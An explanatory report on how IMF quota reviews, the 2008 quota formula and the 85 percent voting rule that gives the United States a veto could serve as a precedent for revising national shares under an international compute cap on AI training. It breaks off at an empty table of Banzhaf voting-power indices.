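# IMF quota reviews as a precedent for revising national shares of a compute cap

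## What are IMF quotas, and how are they revised?

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power available for artificial intelligence, or for training the most capable AI systems. States that signed a treaty with such a cap would have to divide the permitted total among themselves, and a compute share is the part that one state or group of states may use. Some economies would grow faster than others, and some countries would build chip plants and data centres, so after a decade or so the original shares would poorly reflect the signatories' circumstances. The treaty would need a procedure for revising the shares, and the states with the largest shares would have the most to lose from it.

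The International Monetary Fund (IMF), created at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, lends to member countries that have trouble meeting their payments abroad. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which sets how much the member pays into the IMF and largely determines its votes. The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires it to review all quotas at least every five years, and it has completed sixteen general reviews since 1951. Any change in quotas needs 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, with more than 15 percent, can block a revision alone. A compute cap could easily end up with the same arrangement, in which reviews follow a fixed timetable but the party with the largest share can block any change.

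### What a quota is for

Quotas are denominated in special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account and reserve asset, whose value is based on a basket of five major currencies. IMF (2018), a handbook on the organisation's finances, lists four uses for quotas.

Each member pays the IMF a subscription equal to its quota, normally a quarter in SDRs or foreign currency the IMF accepts and the rest in its own currency. The IMF cannot oblige a member to provide more than this, but some members choose to lend more, mainly through the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a set of standing credit lines that supplements the quotas.

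Quotas also determine most voting power. Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each SDR 100,000 of quota. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). The quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, so the other 1,452 must be basic votes. The United States also has 1,452 basic votes, plus roughly 830,000 from its quota. Since 2011, a rule has kept basic votes at 5.502 percent of all votes, however large quotas become.

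Quotas also determine how much a member can borrow. In 2018, a member could normally draw up to 145 percent of its quota in a year and 435 percent in total under the main types of loan, though the IMF could make exceptions. Nepal's January 2022 loan of SDR 282.42 million was equal to 180 percent of its quota, according to The Annapurna Express' *IMF approves four-month extension of Nepal's ECF arrangement*. Finally, when the IMF creates new SDRs, it distributes them in proportion to quotas and attaches no policy conditions. Out of an allocation of SDR 100 billion, the United States would receive about SDR 17.4 billion and Ethiopia about SDR 63 million.

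A single quota has to serve all these uses, which is awkward because members value them differently. A rich country that never expects to borrow has little interest in its loan limit, while a poor country may care more about the limit than about its votes. Members acknowledged this difficulty in 2008, when they agreed that any quota formula should be "consistent with the multiple roles of quotas".

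### Present shares

A member's quota share is its quota as a percentage of all quotas, and its voting share is its percentage of all votes. The two differ slightly because of the basic votes.

| Member | Quota share (%) | Voting share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.42 | 16.49 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 6.14 |
| China | 6.40 | 6.08 |
| Germany | 5.59 | 5.31 |
| India | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| Ethiopia | 0.06 | 0.09 |

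The quota shares of Japan, China, Germany and India come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), the US quota share from Intelpoint's *The U.S. holds the largest IMF quota at 82.99 billion SDRs*, and both Ethiopian figures from Yaregal. The other voting shares are calculated from two parts. Basic votes, divided equally among 191 members, give each about 0.029 percent of total votes, and the remaining 94.498 percent is divided according to quota shares. The results are within a few hundredths of a percentage point of those in the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), which lists the United States at 16.53 percent, Japan at 6.16 percent and China at 6.09 percent.

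Basic votes reduce the United States' voting share by a little under one percentage point and raise the smallest members' shares considerably in relative terms. The Marshall Islands has 0.001 percent of quotas but about 0.03 percent of votes, some thirty times its quota share.

Quota shares have changed considerably since the IMF was founded. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944) set the first quotas at $2,750 million for the United States, $1,300 million for the United Kingdom, $550 million for China and $400 million for India. The United States had about 37 percent of the total for the first forty members, the United Kingdom about 17 percent and China about 7 percent. The United Kingdom now has 4.23 percent, and China's share is also lower than it was at the founding. Not all of this change came from the reviews, since every country that joined later diluted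 the shares of existing members.

### From staff data to payment

In a general review, the IMF examines whether quotas add up to enough money for its lending and whether their distribution still matches members' places in the world economy. IMF (2026) named both questions in a set of guiding principles for future reviews, and added that a single review should avoid "excessive change" in any one member's share.

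A quota review starts with national statistics, which IMF staff update every year. These feed the quota formula, a weighted combination of economic indicators that gives each member a calculated quota share. Negotiators use the calculated shares as a guide but can depart from them. The statistics are always somewhat old. The update in IMF (2025), published that September, stops at 2023, and the one in IMF (2009) stopped at 2007. Staff then write papers on whether the IMF's resources are adequate and how shares could be realigned, which can take years. In the publications list of IMF (2025), the first paper for the Fifteenth Review dates from March 2016 and the closing report from January 2020.

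Members bargain over quotas through the Executive Board, whose 24 directors together represent all members. For a quota review, the directors meet as a Committee of the Whole, and staff tend not to make proposals until they see some prospect of agreement. The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas*, a staff paper of July 2018, argued that the IMF's needs supported an increase but made no proposal because directors still disagreed on the approach. According to the IMF, many directors in that review also wanted to settle the formula, the size of the increase and its distribution as one package. A package allows directors to trade concessions across the three issues, but it also means that a dispute over one can delay the other two.

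The directors bargain mostly over the mix of three kinds of increase. An equiproportional increase raises every quota by the same percentage and leaves all shares unchanged. A selective increase gives some members more than others, and the IMF usually distributes it in proportion to calculated quota shares. An ad hoc increase goes only to named members, on criteria agreed for the occasion. For a given overall increase, a larger selective or ad hoc part shifts shares more.

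The International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), made up of 24 finance ministers, central-bank heads and officials of similar rank, sits above the directors. It normally meets twice a year and can only advise, though its advice often sets the timetable for reviews. In April 2009 the IMFC asked for the Fourteenth Review to finish by January 2011, about two years ahead of schedule, and that year it also set a target of moving 5 percent of quota shares. The directors finished a month before the deadline and exceeded the target. Context.ph's *IMF executive board green lights proposal boosting member country quota contributions* reports that the IMFC gave its guidance on the Sixteenth Review at the 2023 annual meetings in Marrakech. According to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023), staff had the report ready on 27 October for the Executive Board to consider on 7 November.

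The proposal then goes to the Board of Governors, the IMF's highest body, where each member has one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. A change in quotas needs 85 percent of the total voting power, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The governors approved the Sixteenth Review on 15 December 2023 with 92.9 percent (Kipruto, 2023, *IMF greenlights 50% quota boost for global financial stability*).

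After the governors vote, each member's quota stays the same until that member has consented to the new one and paid for it. This rule is in Article III of the Articles, which the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces in full. Members must consent in writing, and in many countries the legislature has to vote first. Under the governors' resolutions, no increase can take effect until members with a set share of all quotas have consented. That share was 70 percent under the Fourteenth Review and is 85 percent under the Sixteenth. By 29 October 2025, nearly two years after the vote on the Sixteenth Review, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented to its increases. Fitzgerald's *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was still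 hoping for approval from the US Congress. The Executive Board can extend the deadline for consent by a simple majority of votes cast, and the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that it did so again in May 2026. The deadline is now 15 November 2026.

Finally, the member pays for its quota increase, a quarter in SDRs or specified foreign currencies and the rest in its own currency. According to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016), members had 30 days to pay under the Fourteenth Review, starting from their own consent or the general entry into force, whichever came later. Most paid promptly, but two members had still not consented to their Fourteenth Review quotas in October 2025, almost fifteen years after the governors' vote.

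### A duty to review, with no duty to change

Article III requires the Board of Governors to conduct a general review at least every five years and, "if it deems it appropriate", to propose an adjustment. The article sets no penalty for finishing late and no fallback distribution if members fail to agree, so in a deadlock every member keeps its existing quota.

The IMF does not always complete quota reviews on time. More than seven years passed between the resolutions that closed the Eighth and Ninth Reviews. The Fifteenth was due by 15 December 2015. The IMF's *Report of the Executive Board to the Board of Governors* recounts that the governors formally regretted that the IMF had missed a date "mandated by the Articles". They closed the review in February 2020, more than four years late.

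The consent rule covers reductions as well as increases, so the other members cannot cut a member's quota against its will. The IMF's table of quota changes since 1944 lists only one cut to a continuing member's quota, which was made in 1948 at Honduras's request. The IMF restored the original amount in 1951. In practice, a member's share falls because other quotas grow faster or because new members join. Bringing shares closer to economic weight, which the IMF calls realignment, has therefore depended on increasing the total.

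The table below gives the outcome of all sixteen reviews and the year of the governors' closing resolution for each. It also includes the 1958/59 increase, which the IMF made between two numbered reviews.

| Review | Resolution | Overall increase (%) | Equiproportional part (percentage points) | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1951 | none | – | – |
| Second | 1956 | none | – | – |
| (1958/59) | 1959 | 60.7 | 50.0 | 1959 |
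| Third | 1960 | none | – | – |
| Fourth | 1965 | 30.7 | 25.0 | 1966 |
| Fifth | 1970 | 35.4 | 25.0 | 1970 |
| Sixth | 1976 | 33.6 | varied by group | 1978 |
| Seventh | 1978 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 1980 |
| Eighth | 1983 | 47.5 | 19.0 | 1983 |
| Ninth | 1990 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 1992 |
| Tenth | 1995 | none | – | – |
| Eleventh | 1998 | 45.0 | 33.75 | 1999 |
| Twelfth | 2003 | none | – | – |
| Thirteenth | 2008 | none | – | – |
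| Fourteenth | 2010 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2016 |
| Fifteenth | 2020 | none | – | – |
| Sixteenth | 2023 | 50.0 | 50.0 | not yet |

The figures up to the Fourteenth Review are from the IMF handbook. Ranck and Smith's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* calls the 2023 increase the first major one since 2010, which confirms that the entry for the Fifteenth Review should be blank.

Seven of the sixteen reviews ended with no quota increase. That count alone is a poor measure of failure, because IMF (2008) describes six of the seven as findings that no increase was needed. But a review that doesn't increase total quotas also leaves countries' shares unchanged, however much the world economy has changed since the previous review.

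Raising total quotas does not necessarily change members' shares, because an equiproportional increase, which is distributed in proportion to existing quotas, leaves shares as they were. Of the 50.9 percent increase that members agreed in 1978, 50 percentage points were equiproportional, as is all of the Sixteenth Review's 50 percent increase. The Sixth Review, by contrast, doubled the quota shares of the major oil exporters on condition that the developing countries' collective share did not fall, so the industrial countries' share had to. The Fourteenth Review's increase was the only one with no equiproportional part.

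Quotas can also change between reviews, because Article III lets any member ask to have its own quota adjusted at any time. The IMF raised China's quota in 1980, when the People's Republic took over the seat from Taiwan. That quota had not increased since the IMF's founding. The IMF raised it again in 2001, after the return of Hong Kong. Saudi Arabia received an increase in 1981, partly because the IMF wanted more usable money during the developing-country debt crisis. In April 2008, three months after the Thirteenth Review ended without an increase, the governors approved ad hoc increases for 54 members. The 85 percent rule applied to these changes as well.

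## How does the quota formula work, and why does it not settle the shares?

IMF members still bargain over quota shares, although the Fund has had quota formulas since 1944 and members adopted the present one in 2008. They do so partly because they also bargain over the formula and partly because they are free to ignore its results. If states agreed at the outset on a formula for compute shares and let statistics drive each later revision, they might still quarrel over the shares.

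The 2008 formula gives each member a calculated quota share:

Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's percentage of the total for all members, so the weighted sum inside the brackets is also a percentage. IMF staff raise each member's sum to the power 0.95, then rescale the results to add up to 100.

### The four variables and the exponent

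The IMF's *2020 Quota Data Update* (2021), which uses data up to 2018, defines the variables as follows.

The formula averages GDP over three years and combines 60 percent of a member's share of world GDP at market exchange rates with 40 percent of its share at purchasing power parity (PPP). PPP adjusts for differences in price levels, so that a haircut in Delhi counts for about as much as a similar one in Zurich. Since GDP as a whole has a weight of 0.50, market-rate GDP has a weight of 0.30 in the full formula and PPP GDP has a weight of 0.20.

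Openness is the five-year average of a country's current receipts plus its current payments. These cover exports and imports of goods and services, income such as interest and dividends, and transfers, including capital transfers. Purchases and sales of financial assets do not count. Because the formula adds receipts and payments, when a country imports components and exports the finished product, both the import and the export raise its openness.

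Variability is meant to show how exposed a country is to sudden swings in its foreign earnings and financing. For each of 13 years, staff add current receipts and net capital inflows. According to the IMF's *2019 Quota Data Update* (2021), they then compare the sum for each of the eleven middle years with the three-year average centered on that year, and take the root mean square of the gaps. They measure the gaps in SDRs and don't adjust for the size of the economy, so a large country whose flows fluctuate by a few percent can have a higher variability share than a small country whose flows halve and double.

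The formula measures reserves as a country's official holdings of foreign currency, SDRs and gold, plus its reserve position in the IMF, averaged over the latest 12 months. It values gold at SDR 35 an ounce, a price from the Bretton Woods era, so a large stock of gold adds very little.

The exponent narrows the differences between members without changing their order. If one member's weighted sum is 100 times another's, its calculated share will be about 79 times as large, because 100 to the power 0.95 is 79.4. An article from the Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, shows the 0.95 as a multiplier, but a multiplier would have no effect because the rescaling would cancel it.

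### China and the Netherlands

The 2020 update lists inputs for China and for the Netherlands, a small and very open economy.

| Variable | Weight | China, share of total (%) | China, weighted | Netherlands, share of total (%) | Netherlands, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (blend) | 0.50 | 16.2 | 8.10 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.30 | 11.1 | 3.33 | 3.6 | 1.08 |
| Variability | 0.15 | 11.7 | 1.755 | 2.7 | 0.405 |
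| Reserves | 0.05 | 28.4 | 1.42 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Weighted sum | | | 14.605 | | 1.94 |

Raising the sums to the power 0.95 gives 12.77 for China and 1.88 for the Netherlands. Rescaling multiplies both by about 1.05, giving calculated shares of 13.4 and 2.0 percent, which match the IMF's published figures. Together, the exponent and the rescaling lower China's share by more than a percentage point and raise the Netherlands' share slightly. The smallest members gain much more proportionally. For example, a weighted sum of 0.01 percent becomes a calculated share of about 0.013 percent.

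GDP makes up 55 percent of China's weighted sum but only 23 percent of the Netherlands' sum, where openness makes up 56 percent. The Dutch quota share at the time was 1.8 percent, already twice the country's share of world GDP, yet the Netherlands was slightly underrepresented according to the formula.

Some results are even more lopsided. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), a study of options for the next quota review, calculates that openness accounts for 70 percent of Luxembourg's result and GDP for 5 percent. In Ireland and Malta, openness accounts for more than 60 percent.

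The calculated shares also move from year to year, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with economic weight. China's rose by 0.57 percentage points in the 2019 update, and the IMF attributed more of that rise to variability than to GDP. China's share of world variability rose from 8.4 to 10.7 percent when staff added one more year of data. In the same update, Liberia's calculated share rose by 42 percent, almost entirely because of variability, while Gabon's fell by 14 percent.

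### Fitting formulas to results

The planners of 1944 based the original formula on national income, reserves, foreign trade and fluctuations in exports, and the present variables descend from those four. Colodenco and colleagues recount that the economic variables made the exercise look neutral and technical, but the planners had chosen the variables and weights to match what the major powers had already agreed. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who worked out the formula in 1943, described this in a memoir half a century later. His superior Harry Dexter White, the chief American planner of the IMF, told him roughly what quotas the leading allies should receive, with Britain's at about half the American quota, and Mikesell looked for weights that would produce those figures. Britain's first quota was close to half the American one.

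Members revised the method in 1962–63 and again in 1983. By the end of the century they were using several formulas side by side, and few people outside the IMF could follow the calculation. In 2000 a panel of outside economists, the Quota Formula Review Group chaired by Richard Cooper of Harvard, proposed a much simpler version. It dropped openness and reserves and kept GDP and variability, with a revised measure of capital flows. To test the proposal, IMF staff had to assemble that measure from detailed series on direct investment, portfolio investment and long-term trade credits and loans.

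The proposal attracted little support as a formula, but it influenced what members asked for next. The IMF recorded that in July 2003 the Executive Board broadly agreed that a new formula should be simpler, have at most four variables and treat GDP as the most important. Directors had also considered a measure of financial openness, but IMF staff advised against it because the concept was doubtful and too few countries had the data. By this point the four variables of the 2008 formula were more or less settled, but their weights and the measure of GDP were not.

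In 2007 IMF staff reported that a simple formula with more weight on market-rate GDP tended to raise the calculated share of the advanced countries as a group. The members had started the reform largely to give more say to fast-growing economies, and many disliked this result. Staff acknowledged the argument that a new formula "should not aim at particular outcomes for groups of members", but they also reported doubts that a larger share for advanced countries would serve the reform's purpose.

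The 2008 formula dealt with this problem by including PPP GDP, which favours most poorer countries, and the exponent, which favours small ones. No economic theory yields a 60–40 blend or an exponent of 0.95, and both look like terms of a compromise. The Board also agreed to review the use of PPP after 20 years, in 2028. The negotiations had lasted nearly two years, and the IMF's list of papers from the period includes additional simulations that directors had requested. The directors could see what each version would give their own countries before they accepted it.

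The formula came with four principles. It should be simple and transparent, suit the several uses of quotas, be feasible to calculate from timely, good and widely available data, and "produce results that are broadly acceptable to the membership". I think the last principle means that members will judge a formula by the shares it gives them, so the formula cannot settle the shares over their objections.

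The governors soon asked for another attempt, telling the Executive Board to complete a comprehensive review of the formula by January 2013 (IMF 2012). Staff produced papers from August 2011 onwards, and the IMF's *Quota Formula Review Initial Considerations* compared openness and variability with members' need for IMF loans. The Board reported on time, at the end of January 2013, but it reaffirmed the four principles and left the 2008 formula in place.

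IMF staff kept testing alternatives. The IMF's *Quota Formula*, an update with data through 2013, included versions that put two thirds of the weight on GDP and one third on openness, versions that dropped variability, and one that compressed shares more, with an exponent of 0.925. The Fifteenth Review then reconsidered the formula and also left it unchanged. By April 2026 the members had agreed to work on a new formula, and the IMF noted that they disagreed on whether the existing one still met all four principles.

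### The arguments over each variable

Members broadly accept GDP as the main variable, and in past reviews they have agreed that its weight could rise, but they disagree about how to measure it. The 2020 inputs show that the choice of measure matters a great deal to some members.

| Member | Share of world GDP at market rates (%) | Share at PPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| China | 15.7 | 16.9 |
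| Japan | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| India | 3.2 | 7.0 |

Supporters of PPP point out that market rates undervalue services in low-wage countries. Exchange rates can also swing sharply while real growth stays steady. Colodenco and colleagues found that PPP GDP is larger than GDP at market rates for 142 of 190 members, so most governments have a direct interest in giving it more weight.

One argument for market rates is that a country's GDP at PPP is a poor guide to how much foreign exchange it could provide. PPP figures also rest on price surveys that statisticians conduct only every few years. When the IMF switched to the 2017 survey, the emerging and developing countries' share of world PPP GDP was 59.8 percent, compared with 62.5 percent under the older survey. That change alone lowered their combined calculated quota share by half a percentage point. IMF staff nevertheless consider the PPP data as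 reliable as the price and GDP statistics behind them. The IMF uses a single quota both to distribute votes, for which PPP seems the better measure, and to assess contributions, for which market rates seem better.

Openness is more divisive because it mainly benefits Europe. The 27 European Union members had 17.5 percent of blended GDP in the 2020 update but 32.0 percent of openness. Defenders of the variable argue that the IMF exists to support international trade and payments, so countries that depend heavily on them should have a larger say.

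Critics object that the openness variable measures gross flows. A gearbox that crosses three borders before it ends up in a finished car is counted at each crossing, though most of its value was added only once. Critics also object that the formula counts trade between France and Germany, which share a currency, but not trade between American states. Defenders reply that France and Germany are separate IMF members, each with its own quota and balance of payments. IMF staff publish openness figures that exclude trade within currency unions, but the formula does not use them.

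Staff have also examined trade measured by value added, a lower weight for openness, and a cap on openness, which the IMF's *Quota Formula* (2013) tested in its annexes. Members adopted none of these. Colodenco and colleagues report a more basic objection from Cooper and his fellow economist Edwin Truman, who argued that openness does not make a country more likely to suffer a severe external financial crisis. Even so, members reaffirmed the importance of openness during the Fifteenth Review. The euro-area countries and the United Kingdom together have about a quarter of the votes, which probably explains much of why openness has stayed in the formula.

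Variability has fewer defenders. It is meant to identify members that may need to borrow, but IMF studies in 2013 and 2014 found no evidence that it does so. Advanced economies account for 53 percent of world variability, and the variable follows openness so closely that it mostly duplicates it. In a note on quota realignment, G20 Brazil (2024) observed that openness and variability together determine 45 percent of the outcome, mostly to the advantage of developed countries. Variability can also dominate an individual country's result, as it does for Iceland, where it contributes 87 percent.

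Variability is a poor measure of need, but dropping it from the formula would hurt many developing countries. According to Colodenco and colleagues, 113 of 153 emerging and developing economies have a larger share of world variability than of world GDP. In sub-Saharan Africa, variability makes up 21 percent of the weighted sum, although its weight in the formula is only 15 percent. If members moved that weight to GDP, much of the benefit would go to the largest economies. Because variability can raise a needy country's quota, that country's government has reason to keep it until someone offers a better measure.

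Reserves have the smallest weight but can matter a lot to countries that hold large amounts. Switzerland had 7.0 percent of world reserves in the 2020 update and 0.7 percent of blended GDP, so reserves contributed about as much to its result as GDP did, at a tenth of the weight. Supporters regard reserves as a sign that a member can provide usable currency when the IMF needs it. Opponents say the variable rewards governments for holding more reserves than they need. It also gives little to countries whose currencies others hold as reserves, such as the United States, which had 1.1 percent of world reserves, compared with China's 28.4 percent.

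Some members want the formula to recognise voluntary contributions, such as loans through the New Arrangements to Borrow. The IMF has often relied on this money, and a government that lends more than its quota requires can reasonably ask for something in return. But giving votes in exchange for loans would favour members with money to spare, and a loan can expire while the extra quota remains. Members would also have to decide which contributions to count and over what period. The IMF publishes figures on voluntary contributions alongside the quota data, but they do not affect calculated shares.

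### Why the result does not bind negotiators

The IMF's Articles of Agreement contain no quota formula and name no variables, and the principles of April 2026 do not make a formula binding either. Under those principles, quota formulas should continue to guide adjustments, together with "other considerations deemed relevant by the membership". In October 2009, the IMFC likewise called for a shift in quota shares with the formula "as a basis to work from".

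Even when negotiators use the formula, they normally apply it to only part of an increase. Japan's quota share is 6.47 percent, and its calculated share in the 2024 update was 4.34 percent. Even if members raised total quotas by 50 percent and distributed the whole increase by the formula, the new quotas would make up only a third of the enlarged total. Japan's share would therefore fall about a third of the way to its calculated share, to 5.76 percent.

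Colodenco and colleagues cite figures showing that equiproportional increases, which raise every quota by the same percentage, have made up about 70 percent of past quota increases. If the formula distributed the rest, only a tenth of the enlarged total would follow the calculated shares, and Japan's share would fall to 6.26 percent. At that pace, a country could remain far from its calculated share for decades, even if its economy never changed.

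Negotiators can also use a different measure for part of an increase. In the Fourteenth Review, they based ad hoc increases on GDP alone and protected the poorest members from losses that the formula would have caused. Such departures may be sensible, but they mean that members still have to negotiate the shares after agreeing on a formula.

The IMF measures the gap between calculated and actual shares by adding up the shortfalls of all members whose actual share is below their calculated one. The total rose to 13.3 percentage points in the 2019 update, from 12.5 a year earlier. China accounted for more than half of the 2019 total.

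Closing the gap by applying the formula in full would reduce the shares of some poor countries as well as some rich ones. Colodenco and colleagues calculated the effect with the 2024 data. Sub-Saharan Africa's quota share would fall from 3.53 to 2.72 percent, and that of Latin America and the Caribbean from 7.92 to 6.46 percent. The quarter of members with the lowest incomes would lose about a sixth of their combined share. The United States would drop to 14.78 percent of quotas and 13.99 percent of votes. That would be too few votes to block a later revision, but the change could not pass unless the United States voted for it.

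## How can one member block a change in shares?

The United States can block a change in shares because the IMF's Articles of Agreement protect existing quotas with three rules. Any change in quotas needs an 85 percent majority, and each member can refuse a change to its own quota. The third rule protects the first two, since amending the Articles takes at least 85 percent of the votes and three-fifths of the members. A treaty on compute shares could include any of these rules without the others.

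### The three locks

Article III of the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020) requires "an eighty-five percent majority of the total voting power" for "any change in quotas". The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, which leaves 83.51 percent for the other 190 members. Even if all of them agreed, they would be about 1.5 percentage points short of the required majority.

The same article provides that "the quota of a member shall not be changed until the member has consented". Tuvalu, with 1,477 votes out of about five million, has the same right as the United States to block a change to its own quota, but it cannot use that right to stop an increase for China. Without the 85 percent rule, the other members could still reduce the US share by raising their own quotas and leaving the US quota unchanged.

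In the United States, consent depends on Congress. A 2009 provision of the U.S. Code lets the US governor at the IMF accept an increase of SDR 4,973.1 million in the US quota, but only to the extent that Congress has appropriated the money in advance. The Treasury can therefore vote for a revision that Congress holds up, as happened with the 2010 reform.

The governors can also make one member's consent a condition for everyone else's increase. The IMF's resolution on the Sixteenth Review requires consent from members with 85 percent of quotas, and the members other than the United States have only 82.6 percent. This threshold comes from the resolution, not the Articles, so the governors could set a lower one next time. The Fourteenth Review's threshold was 70 percent, which the other members could meet without the United States.

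The third lock is the amendment rule in Article XXVIII. After the governors approve an amendment, "three-fifths of the members, having eighty-five percent of the total voting power" must accept it. Three-fifths of 191 members is 115, so any 77 members could block an amendment by refusing to accept it, however few votes they had. Amendments still pass, but the one that fixed the proportion of basic votes came into force almost three years after the governors voted for it in 2008. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* shows that 117 members had accepted it by then. In the IMF's record for the amendment of 2010, the members that accepted had 94.04 percent of the votes, including 16.74 percent held by the United States. Without the United States, they would have had 77.3 percent, short of the required 85.

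The consent rule is even harder to change, because every member has to accept the amendment, including any whose voting rights the IMF has suspended. The other members also can't expel a member for blocking a revision. The Articles allow expulsion only when a member persistently fails to meet its obligations, and voting against new quotas doesn't breach any obligation. Expulsion also requires 85 percent of the votes.

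### The 15.84 percent line

Since votes follow quotas almost exactly, it is easy to work out how far the US quota share could fall before the veto disappeared. In percentages, with 0.0288 for each member's equal portion of the basic votes:

Voting share = 0.94498 × quota share + 0.0288

A quota share of 17.42 percent gives 16.49 percent of the votes, the same figure that *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) reports for the United States. A voting share of 15 percent corresponds to a quota share of 15.84 percent. The United States needs a quota share above 15.84 percent to block a change on its own, because if it had exactly 15 percent of the votes, the other members would have the 85 percent they need to pass the change.

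The United States' quota share is now 1.58 percentage points above the level it needs to keep its veto. If its quota stayed at SDR 83 billion while everyone else's grew, it would lose the veto once total quotas had risen by 10 percent. That is a small increase by the standards of past reviews, but the whole increase has never gone to other members.

An increase distributed by the quota formula would reduce the American share much more slowly. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that the formula would give the United States 14.78 percent of quotas. If members doubled total quotas and distributed the entire increase by the formula, the US quota share would fall to 16.10 percent and its voting share to 15.24 percent, so it could still block the next revision. Removing the veto would require an increase of about 148 percent, and the largest in any review so far was 100 percent.

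Members could also dilute the US vote by raising basic votes. With present quotas, basic votes would have to rise from 5.502 percent of all votes to a little over 14 percent to end the US veto. That would take an amendment, which the United States could block.

Recent reforms have only slightly reduced the margin that protects the United States' veto. An IMF table (2010) puts the American share of votes at 17.02 percent before the changes that began in 2006, 16.73 percent after the 2008 reform and 16.48 percent under the 2010 proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) said the 2010 reform would slightly reduce American voting power and leave the veto in place. Its later report, *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), describes the United States as underrepresented by choice, having accepted a smaller share over the years to make room for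 new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting the veto.

### From 80 to 85 percent

The original threshold was lower. The Articles as printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large required a four-fifths majority for any change in quotas, and the consent of the member concerned. The United States had about a third of the votes among the first forty members, far more than the 20 percent it needed to block a change. Britain had about 16 percent, too little to block a change under the four-fifths rule but enough under the present one.

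Members raised the threshold in two steps. An amendment that took effect in 1969 required 85 percent for quota changes arising from a general review. A second amendment, in force since 1978, extended the 85 percent rule to all other quota changes and to amendments of the Articles, for which four-fifths had been enough. By the late 1970s the US share of votes was close to 20 percent and falling, so the US would soon have lost its veto over amendments under the four-fifths rule.

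The higher threshold most clearly benefited the United States, which can now contribute a smaller share of the IMF's money and still keep its veto. Under an 80 percent threshold, it would now need more than 21.1 percent of quotas, or about SDR 101 billion, to block a change alone. Under the 85 percent threshold, it needs a little over SDR 75 billion.

The 85 percent rule also let groups with between 15 and 20 percent of the votes block a revision. The six founding members of the European Economic Community, for instance, now have 15.7 percent between them, which would not have been enough under the old 80 percent rule.

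### Which groups could block together

No other member can block a revision by itself. Japan, which has the second-largest quota, would need a share almost two and a half times as large. No two members other than the United States can block a revision together, but some groups of three can. The table below adds up the votes that Petróczy lists for each member.

| Group | Voting share (%) | Could block at 85%? | Could block at 80%? |
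|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | yes | no |
| Japan, China and Germany | 17.5 | yes | no |
| Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy | 16.4 | yes | no |
| The 27 European Union members | 25.5 | yes | yes |
| The G7 without the United States | 24.7 | yes | yes |
| Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa | 14.1 | no | no |
| The same five and Indonesia | 15.1 | yes | no |
| 45 countries in sub-Saharan Africa | 4.6 | no | no |

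The European Union's 25.5 percent matters for realignment because several European countries would lose share under a formula that gave less weight to openness. They could stop such a revision even if the United States supported it. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS group, are less than one percentage point short of a veto, and Indonesia's votes would give them one. A veto would do little for countries that want larger shares, since blocking a revision leaves existing shares in place, but they might still use it to reject an increase that offered them too little.

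A group also needs its members to vote together to block a change, whereas the United States can block one alone. The European Union's members have different interests in a quota review, and their block would fail if even some of them supported the change.

### Old shares decide the vote on new ones

The process is circular because members vote on a new distribution of quotas with the votes the old distribution gave them. China would have about 12.7 percent of the votes if its quota share equaled its calculated share, which was 13.4 percent in the 2020 update, but it would vote on that change with its present 6.1 percent. The United States, by contrast, can use its present votes to defend its veto.

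A policy brief from T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised Brazil's G20 presidency, says the United States also has an effective veto over changes to the quota formula. The Articles set no special majority for changing the formula, but a new formula affects quotas only once members use it in a proposal, which needs 85 percent of the voting power.

Members could try to get around the veto by lowering the threshold or increasing basic votes, but either change would require an amendment, on which they would vote with their present shares. Admitting a new member would dilute every existing member's share, and the Articles set no special majority for it, so in principle this route avoids the veto. But the new member would need a quota of about SDR 47 billion, roughly one and a half times China's, to push the United States below the share it needs to block a change. No country outside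 the IMF has an economy nearly large enough for such a quota.

If the United States fell below 15.84 percent, it could not restore its position alone. Members with 85 percent of the votes would have to approve the increase in its share, and other groups could then block it. An American government therefore has reason to protect the last percentage point even in years when it has no particular revision to block.

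Shares have changed despite this circularity. The United States' share of the votes has fallen from about a third to about a sixth, and it accepted reductions along the way. Its veto let it limit how far a revision could go, but it has been fairly flexible as long as its share stayed above the 15 percent it must exceed to keep that veto.

### What voting-power indices add

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The largest member can pass the motion with the support of either of the others. Those two together are one vote short, so the member with 49 votes has no more influence over the result than the member with one.

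The Banzhaf index measures this across every possible coalition. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Each member's index is the number of times it is critical, as a percentage of the total for all members. In the example, the largest member is critical three times and each of the others once, so their indices are 60, 20 and 20 percent.

Dennis Leech, an economist at the University of Warwick, applied such indices to the IMF in the 1990s. Leech (1998), in *Power Relations in the IMF*, found that American power declines as the required majority rises. Petróczy repeated the exercise with the votes of all 191 members. These are her results for a simple majority and for 85 percent:

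| Member | Banzhaf index at 50% | Banzhaf index at 85% | Share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
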